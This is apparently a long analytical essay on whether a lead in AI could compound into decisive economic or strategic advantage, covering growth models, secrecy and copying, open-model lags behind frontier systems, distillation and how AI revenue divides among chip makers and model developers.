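| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

This is why a lead's length in time, compared with the doubling time, matters more than its size when the explosion starts. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow by 3 percent a year. If both later speed up until they double every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy becomes 128 times as large as its rival's. But a country that is twice as large when economies already double every month is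 only one month ahead, and it could lose that lead through a single theft of its methods.

The same arithmetic applies to software. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, where the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a developer three months behind would start with 63 percent of the leader's efficiency. Seventeen months later it would have about an eleventh of the leader's efficiency, so it would need about eleven times as many chips to match the leader.

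An actor has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", even if it never uses them. No single ratio of wealth or technology corresponds to this, so there is no fixed number of doublings that would let a leader rule over everyone else. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, but the United States can't simply dictate to a government that has nuclear weapons.

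Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate the lead needed for such an advantage from military history. He argued that one warship of a new type could often defeat the combined fleet of the previous type, and that the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. He concluded from such cases that a lead of about 30 years would have been enough in the industrial era. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

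But the Germany of 1939 had also spent those decades building factories and weapons. An AI developer four months ahead might have designs that would normally have taken 30 years to develop, but only four months' worth of new factories. A lead of months is equivalent to a lead of decades only if production speeds up as much as research does.

### Could a country get there just by growing?

Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He sets aside military force and describes his conclusions as tentative.

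Davidson's argument starts from the loop in which output pays for more AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth keeps accelerating. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, his argument doesn't apply. If growth does accelerate and no country trades or shares technology, the largest economy eventually produces almost all of the world's output.

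Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade grow together. Suppose the leader in the two-actor example, with 2 units, instead faces three followers with 1 unit each. If the followers pool their stocks, they have 167 units at time 1 and the leader has 23. Davidson therefore thinks a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

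The United States produces about 25 percent of world output and China about 20 percent. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 72 percent and China to 67. This is a loose comparison. Britain's rise took four centuries and left 92 percent of output elsewhere, so it doesn't show that one country can get past half. An American-led bloc that included the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already produce about 50.5 percent by Davidson's figures, but losing one member could take it below half.

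No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade would hurt the leader too. Davidson imagines a case where this cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with 60 percent of total output would keep that share. Its output would then return to its old level in 19 months if it doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a better deal.

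Whether the leader keeps its majority depends on how evenly the damage is spread. If its output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's combined output fell from 40 to 20, it would be left with only half the total. An American leader might well suffer more than its rivals because it depends on foreign suppliers such as TSMC and ASML.

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new methods that everyone else can then copy. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, with its single chart, made similar reasoning models much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can train other systems on its answers, and those who buy chips or robots can take them apart to learn how they work.

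Commerce would also tend to spread power among countries. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by combining their AI with foreign factories. If a German company uses an American system to learn how to build advanced robots, the robots will be in Germany and can build the next generation there. A monopolist might charge enough to keep most of the profit, but if several American companies compete for the contract, the German company may keep most of it.

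To prevent this, a government would have to forbid sales that make its own companies richer, and it would risk losing the customers to a rival country's AI. Davidson sees two ways such a ban might come about. A small group might seize control of the country in a coup and pursue dominance for its own sake. Or an American-led bloc might try to outgrow authoritarian states, and the current controls on AI chips are a first step toward that. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same.

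He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. This seems reasonable given the premises, though it means dominance depends at least as much on politics as on the growth law. The leader would have to accept slower growth now for a larger share later, and most governments have trouble imposing that kind of sacrifice on their own industries.

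### Would secrecy make the lead larger?

Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be easier than this suggests and would widen the lead. People leak and steal secrets at a human pace, so speeding up research a hundredfold wouldn't increase leaks a hundredfold. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo points out that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. An AI project can also run on investors' money for years without selling a product that reveals its methods.

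He adds a simple model to show that a leader doesn't have to produce more ideas than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose a leader makes 12 innovations a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and they all keep their innovations secret. After two years the leader has 24 innovations and each rival has 20, although the rivals have made 180 between them. If innovations also speed up research, the leader's margin grows.

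This model has two weaknesses. Secrecy alone doesn't produce a runaway lead, because the leader's advantage stays at 20 percent if innovations don't speed up research. And if the nine rivals trade secrets with one another, they have 180 innovations to the leader's 24. Kokotajlo later added a note that the original argument contained "a big mistake", and he never wrote the improved version he had promised. His original estimate of a more than 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over therefore deserves little weight.

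The point about human speed remains a separate argument, and Davidson replies that copying would speed up too. If AI can design a product a hundred times faster than people can, it should also be able to reverse-engineer a finished product a hundred times faster. He also expects most technology to spread through sales and publications, which secrecy about research does little to stop.

Which of them is right depends on how good the followers' AI is. Suppose people need two years to copy a product while the leader advances at a hundred times the normal pace. By the time they finish, the leader has made 200 years of ordinary progress, and the copy is worthless. If the followers' AI copies a hundred times faster than people do, copying takes a week, and the copy is two ordinary years out of date, just as it would be today. During an explosion, a follower six months behind may have far weaker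 AI than the leader, which supports Kokotajlo's view. But if competing companies sell AI abroad that is nearly as good as their best, even a country that develops no AI of its own can copy products quickly.

### Copying against feedback

Whether copying closes a gap faster than feedback opens it also depends on how people use AI. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc with two main gaps between them. One is in the quality of their AI and the other in how widely they use it, both measured in logarithms. After any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

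change in quality gap = learning × use gap − copying × quality gap

change in use gap = adoption × quality gap − saturation × use gap

Learning is how much wider use helps developers improve their AI. Adoption is how much better AI widens its use. Copying and saturation are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. The gaps grow if

learning × adoption > copying × saturation

If copying and saturation are both 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04. If learning and adoption are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though its technology keeps leaking.

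A shortage of chips would seem to hold the leader back, but Sytsma shows that it can also protect the lead. When hardware limits how much AI each bloc can use, the loop runs through money. Higher income buys more chips, more chips allow wider use, and wider use improves the AI. If investment adjusts quickly, the gaps then grow when

learning × reinvestment > copying × (erosion − reinvestment)

Here reinvestment is how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap, and erosion is how fast the hardware gap would close by itself. If copying and erosion are both 0.15 and reinvestment is 0.05, the leader pulls away when learning is above 0.3.

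Copying eroded the great technological leads of the past, such as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, according to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*. In these equations, that means learning and adoption were too weak to outweigh copying. Nobody has measured the strength of learning or adoption for advanced AI.

Sytsma therefore ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The gaps closed in only about a fifth of them, and the length of the initial head start hardly changed that fraction. It did affect how far ahead the leader got. When investment adjusted quickly, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold income gap within 20 years in 46 percent of runs, and a two-year one did so in 62 percent.

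These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the model's assumptions. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap feeds on itself uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so a lead in quality reinforced itself in about five eighths of the runs by assumption. A more informative result is that only 82 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap lacked a self-reinforcing lead in quality, and reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of those. In this model, a leader could thus pull extremely far ahead without AI that directly speeds up its own improvement, but rarely did.

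### One company against the world

A company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a country could, because one management can decide what to sell, but it would start from a much smaller base. In Davidson's scenario, a company automates AI research before its rivals do, then secures its monopoly by buying most of the world's AI compute, lobbying the government or sabotaging competitors. This gives it control of nearly all high-quality cognitive labour, but it still needs factories, machines and robots to turn that labour into goods.

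The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion worth, more than the four biggest buyers of AI hardware together plan to invest in 2026, would have to double its holdings nearly nine times to match that. If rivals caught up in AI after nine months, the company's factories and robots would have to double every month to get there first. Davidson guessed that soon after AI reached human level, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would give rivals nearly nine years to catch up. He later added that the relevant moment is the end of a software explosion, when much better AI might build things much faster.

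He still thinks this outcome is unlikely, though surprisingly plausible. The last step is probably the weakest, because a company that doubles its factories every month needs land, ore, power and permits in a country whose government can see what is happening.

### What would stop the leader?

Physical limits eventually stop every explosion and let followers catch up. Suppose that in the example with p = 1.5 no stock can exceed 10,000 units. The leader reaches this limit at time 1.39, when the follower has 11 units. The follower reaches it at time 1.98, and the two are equal again. The leader therefore stays ahead for 0.59 after reaching the limit, the same as its original lead in time, unless it uses that period to keep the follower from catching up.

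Davidson thinks a capability explosion could put power in one actor's hands through the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. Suppose a country that temporarily produces 90 percent of world output claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources. When the other countries reach the same level of technology, it still has nine times as much energy and material as all of them together. Claiming resources in proportion to output can make a temporary share permanent, but it doesn't increase that share. The share would increase only if the first country to arrive could take everything. Davidson leaves open whether that is possible, and other countries might use force to prevent it if they saw it coming.

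Followers can counter a leader by forming a coalition, if they do it early enough. The earlier example of pooled stocks shows that several small actors can together overtake a leader that is larger than any of them. Kokotajlo doubts that they could share AI research, because he thinks it depends on a few brilliant people who talk face to face. That argument was more convincing in 2019 than it is now. Once AI systems do much of the research, coalition members can share those systems by copying a file, although they still have to trust one another with it.

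He also replies that a successful coalition is just another project with a decisive advantage. That is true, but its members would have to share power, and they would have reason to worry that some of them would later split off and outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth. If 51 of them trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody else. A shared ideology could still persuade them to take the risk, and a single country faces less of it because its government can stop part of the economy from splitting off.

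An embargo acts directly on the feedback. Sytsma took simulated runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap and added restrictions on chips, supply chains and infrastructure, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs in which better AI didn't directly speed up its own improvement. In runs where it did, they prevented the gap only 6 percent of the time, and even the strongest restrictions did so only about 12 percent of the time. Restrictions worked better when they started earlier. They might work less well in practice, because the simulation leaves out the follower's losses from reduced trade, and because a follower that makes nothing the leader needs can't impose an effective embargo.

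Followers could use force to restrain the leader even when trade gives them no leverage. They could sabotage or attack its data centres, and a state with nuclear weapons could threaten a nuclear strike. A country with 90 percent of world output might still be unable to dominate one with 1 percent, as long as the smaller country's nuclear missiles would survive a first strike. A very large technological lead might eventually let the leader find and destroy those missiles, but the smaller country would have strong reason to act before then.

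Governments have begun to receive advice along these lines. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that the United States rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead uses the Cold War as its model. It proposes deterring conflict and making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption.

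Unlike sabotage, their approach gives a state less reason to attack early, because the state can expect to survive a rival's lead. A state that expects to lose everything may attack, so belief in a decisive strategic advantage could start a war whether or not such an advantage is possible.

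## Do actors with less hardware catch up?

Actors behind the leader still get better AI every year, because the chips and algorithms they can use improve too. A small developer can eventually train a system as good as the leader's old one. By then the leader usually has a better system, so it matters how far ahead the leader is and how much of an advantage that lead gives.

### Two effects of falling costs

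Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe AI training as two conversions. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on hardware (f_h). Operations produce performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms (f_a):

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

As both conversions improve over time, any given level of performance gets cheaper and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given budget, including the largest, also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

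Costs can fall quickly. Training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Suppose every level of performance gets four times cheaper each year, and two developers spend $100 million and $1 million on each training run. A new capability costs $400 million today. After one year it costs $100 million, and the richer developer reaches it. The poorer one has to wait until the cost has fallen another hundredfold:

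wait = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost) = log 100 ÷ log 4 = 3.3 years

By then, the richer developer's $100 million buys what would have cost $10 billion when that developer first reached the capability. Faster progress in efficiency would shorten the wait, but the richer developer would still have a hundred times as much compute.

The example keeps budgets constant, but real leaders have spent more and more. Training the best new system therefore gets more expensive, even as matching an old one gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. At the chip rent and utilisation assumed earlier, a run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion.

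Small developers catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves performance on that task. But when a small gain in performance makes a system useful for something new, the leader may have a monopoly on that use until costs fall.

### The Meek Models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually make the leader's extra spending nearly worthless. In their model, a small developer always has $1,000 to spend on training. The leader also starts with $1,000, but its budget grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). Prediction error follows a scaling law:

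error = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

A budget of $1,000 initially buys about 10²⁰ operations, which leaves 0.85 of reducible error above the floor of 1.7. After t years, the gap between the two developers is

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Here 3.9 is the yearly growth factor of the small developer's effective compute (1.4 × 2.8), and 14 is the leader's (3.9 × 3.6). The gap between their errors widens for about 3.3 years, then narrows as both errors approach the same floor.

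| Year | Leader's budget | Small developer's reducible error | Leader's reducible error | Gap | Small developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | None |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 7.2 years |

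Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson set year 0 at 2017, when $1,000 was enough for a state-of-the-art run. The timing of the gap's peak depends on the scaling-law exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older scaling law, they find that the gap peaks after about ten years.

The last column, calculated from the same equations, shows how long ago the leader had the small developer's present error. This lag keeps growing because the leader's effective compute grows faster. Under these equations, low-budget models never match high-budget ones, although the gap in prediction error narrows. The title of a research brief on the paper, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), however, suggests that they soon could.

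### Does a small gap in error matter?

The gap closes because Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson measure it by subtracting the leader's error from the small developer's. As both errors shrink towards zero, the difference between them shrinks too, whatever happens to their ratio. The small developer's reducible error is seven times the leader's in year 10 and nineteen times in year 15. As with the scaling laws discussed earlier, the conclusion depends largely on the choice of unit.

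They defend their unit by asking how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5 percent chance of a mistake, their formula gives about 2.65 ÷ gap tokens, which is 13 tokens in year 3 and about 80 in year 15. A person would need far more text, but 80 tokens is only a short paragraph, so the two models would still be quite different.

A narrow gap in benchmark scores can hide a large difference in usefulness. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for release date and developer, they found that ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

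If that held for the two developers in the *Meek Models* example, the leader's odds of answering a question correctly would be about 80 times the small developer's after ten years. When the small developer's system answered 90 percent of questions correctly, the leader's would answer 99.9 percent. The gap would be much wider on long jobs. If mistakes are independent and a single one would ruin a fifty-step job, the small developer's system would succeed 0.5 percent of the time and the leader's 93 percent. *Meek Models* reports a milder version of this effect, finding that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers.

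They also assume that the task never changes, since both systems learn to predict the same human text. But a leader can use reinforcement learning, or data that other AI systems generate, to teach skills that are rare or absent in human text, which the scaling law doesn't cover. The three researchers acknowledge they are uncertain about their model in such cases.

In a contest, even a small lead can be decisive. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that players with growing compute may keep extending their lead over opponents in competitive games, though returns may diminish as play approaches perfection. Nobody seems close to perfect play in computer security or war, so that limit does little to help actors with less compute there.

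### Do small developers get the same algorithms?

In the equations, the small developer also gets every improvement in algorithms immediately. If it got none of them and only its chips improved, the gap would peak at 0.55 after nearly six years and would still be 0.39 after fifteen, instead of 0.03. The predicted convergence therefore depends heavily on how well knowledge spreads.

Even knowledge that everyone shares may help large developers more. Gundlach and colleagues, who include the three *Meek Models* researchers, draw this conclusion from their experiments with LSTMs and transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for their results. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their runs kept growing. If their supply of compute had been fixed, they might have found methods that make better use of small runs, as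 university laboratories do to some extent.

Developers also differ in how well they use the same compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period they studied, while the most efficient developer got up to 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did. One possible reason they list is training on other models' outputs, so part of this efficiency may come from copying.

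Those differences matter most for small models. The training compute of the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. The major developers needed 50 times less compute to reach a fixed, low score at the end of the period than at the start. The reduction was close to 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. These are statistical associations and may partly reflect other differences between developers, but they fit Pilz and colleagues' account well, because old capabilities needed much less compute over time while new ones still took a great deal of hardware.

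### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models, or open models, are models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers usually have less compute than the companies behind the best closed models, so the time open models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly developers with less compute catch up.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models. Epoch AI uses its general capabilities index. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks and separates public ones from private ones, whose questions are harder to train on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of computer hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results on hacking and on reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

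| Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models tune them to public tests or let test questions into the training data. Some of the difference may be measurement error, because testers often run open models through outside companies, which sometimes degrade them slightly. The lag in real work could be longer than any of these figures, since large developers of closed models learn from more business customers.

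AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model from November 2025. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025. Epoch AI's later figure does not show further narrowing, though it comes from a different test. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

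The lag between countries is similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index in that period was American.

All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now. Open models may take longer to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, the same as a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model already scored 60. Epoch AI's four-month estimate corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its own index, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually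 large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April.

The size of the gap at the frontier may not matter much to users whose tasks a lagging model can already do. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, a celebrated open model released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. But they think newer open models can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

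### What a small budget can run

Few people need to train a model, because they can download one or pay to use one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also consider a user who can spend one cent per million tokens. They assume that the price of running a model of given performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest rate in the price data they use. If the price falls tenfold, the user can run a model with ten times as many parameters, which takes about a hundred times as much compute to train properly. The user's gap to the frontier therefore closes much faster than the small developer's, and it disappears once the user can afford to run the best model, if its owner makes it available.

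Their data partly support this. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens got closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. But the gap between open models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to stay constant or grow, though they call those data inconclusive.

Newer prices also favour users with small budgets. AISI calculates that, on tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed model it matched cost $15.17. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for its closed equivalent. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

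These users depend on a developer that can pay to train a model and is willing to give it away. Meta used to champion open models but has been moving towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. If the remaining developers followed, people without much hardware could still rent access to models, but the models' owners could raise the price or cut them off.

### How capability spreads

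A lag of a few months is surprisingly short for developers with so little compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Since effective compute at the frontier has grown about 14-fold a year, a developer with a tenth as much training compute and equally good methods should trail by log 10 ÷ log 14 = 0.87 years, or about ten months. That is close to the lag on private benchmarks but much longer than the four months on Epoch AI's general index. The lag on the index may be shorter because the developers' training runs differ by less than their total spending. Tuning to public tests may also explain some of the difference, and copying probably helps too.

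The most direct way to copy a model is to train on its outputs, which is often called distillation. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This doesn't take much data. One group distilled DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs.

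Small copies lose broad ability faster than narrow skills. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics test and 71.5 percent on difficult science questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it still scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed across a broad range of tasks several-fold, though not tenfold. A developer that copies a model this way still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a system that reasons well in many settings.

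Capability also spreads through published research, news of others' successes and staff who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using several times less training compute.

However, these channels carry knowledge in both directions. Leading developers also read open research, and they can hire the best people from smaller rivals. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If both sides learn the same amount, a tenfold difference in hardware remains a tenfold difference in effective compute. Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has little to learn from a weaker model's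 answers.

Secrecy slows most ways of catching up. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders must then rely on leaks, new employees or their own discoveries. A leader can also keep its strongest model for itself or selected customers, which prevents rivals from training on its answers. Stealing the model's parameters would get around this secrecy and save the thief the cost of training.

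### If progress speeds up

At today's pace, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so followers four months behind the leader have about 2.4 times less of it. They can tolerate this gap in most markets. If AI progressed ten times as fast, a four-month lag would leave them with about 6,600 times less. To keep the gap at 2.4-fold, they would have to cut their lag to 12 days.

Actors with less hardware would find it hard to catch up, because a follower that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, the training run alone would leave the follower about 730-fold behind. Better AI would help followers copy and train faster, but the leader could run more of the best AI on its own research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed fixed.

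If developers withheld their models, followers would be further behind than the measured lags indicate. Those lags start when a closed model is released, so if a developer uses a model internally for three months first, a measured lag of four months is a true lag of seven. During a capability explosion, a leader would have strong reasons to use its best system for research and delay selling it, so the true lag could grow while the measured one stayed at four months.

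A short lag is also dangerous, because it gives defenders less time. AISI sees the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. If progress sped up, more dangerous abilities would spread in the same number of months, and organisations would still need time to install fixes. Closed models can help find and repair software flaws, but Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology a better model may not make up for the attacker's advantage.

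If progress speeds up a lot, a lag of a few months is therefore unlikely to stay harmless. Followers would be safe from a leader only if copying sped up about as much as research and the leader kept releasing its best models. Neither seems likely to happen by itself.

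## How does control of hardware turn into wealth and political power?

An actor that stays ahead in AI still has to turn its systems into money and influence. It has to share the money with suppliers, customers and workers. Governments, rivals and local residents can resist its influence.

### Who keeps what customers pay

When a business buys work from an AI system, it usually pays a model developer. The developer pays the owner of a data centre, who has already paid Nvidia or another designer for the chips. The business also gains if the work is worth more to it than the price.

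Suppose a job is worth $10 to the customer and costs $3 to do: $1 each for making the chips, running the data centre and building the model. Who gets the other $7 depends on what is scarce:

- If chips are scarce but data centres and good models are plentiful, the chip maker can raise its price until it gets nearly all of the $7.
- If only one developer has a model that can do the job, and everything else is plentiful, most of the $7 goes to that developer.
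- If buyers can choose between several suppliers at every stage, the price falls towards $3 and the customer keeps the difference.

At present the chip maker does best:

| Company | Latest quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | To 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Profit of $77.5 billion | Published results |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | Published results |
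| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | Loss of about $10.9 billion | Unnamed sources |

Nvidia's revenue is from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and its operating profit is from Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Anthropic's revenue is from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites one unnamed person for OpenAI's revenue. Both developers' operating losses are from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and the OpenAI figure also comes from an unnamed source.

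OpenAI's more recent sales are even less certain. In October, unnamed sources told Reuters that its revenue had reached an annual pace of $50 billion and that the company projected $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The pace was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two developers also count revenue differently, so the gap between them is only approximate.

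Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as net income. Anthropic, by contrast, spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing power in the first half of 2026, and at least 17 cents on fees to channel partners, companies that sell Claude for it. The three largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). They also rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it and sell competing models. They can see its prices and could favour their own models over Claude.

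### How profit moves along the chain

A developer can keep more when its model is in demand. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and it made its first operating profit that quarter. Then OpenAI released better models and cut its prices. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from over 140 percent to 47 percent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and it made a loss again. Other causes may have contributed, but this is what we would expect from the example above when a second developer can do the same job.

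Some of Nvidia's profit may also be moving to its suppliers. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributes the latest increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory chips. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to 71–72 percent in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). On expected revenue of $130 billion, that means about $4 billion less gross profit than at the current margin. If higher memory prices are the reason, memory-chip makers are getting some of the profit Nvidia used to keep.

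A surplus of computing power would hurt developers first. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its customers can leave at any time, so weaker demand would squeeze its margins, Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Some of its other contracts are more flexible. From 2027, it can cancel a lease with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

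If developers couldn't pay, data-centre owners would also lose money, but the richest could buy whatever was left. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A fall in the industry's total value could therefore increase the leader's share of it.

Hardware companies also profit from AI as shareholders. Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of Anthropic. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, Google and Nvidia each bought another $10 billion worth, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought smaller amounts, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). These shares generally carry no votes. Anthropic will pay some of the money back to the same companies for chips and data centres,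 so part of their sales depends on their own investments.

Anthropic raised about $104.8 billion from these sales, more than three times its revenue in the first nine months of the year. At $2 per chip-hour, the money raised would rent a million H100s for six years. So for now, how much hardware AI companies can afford depends more on what investors expect AI to earn than on what it earns today.

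### When income moves from workers to hardware owners

So far this is a division among companies and their customers. AI could also change how much of the economy's income goes to workers. The production function from the earlier discussion of tasks that AI can't do shows when this happens. With ρ = −1 it is

output = 1 ÷ (f² ÷ L + (1 − f)² ÷ N)

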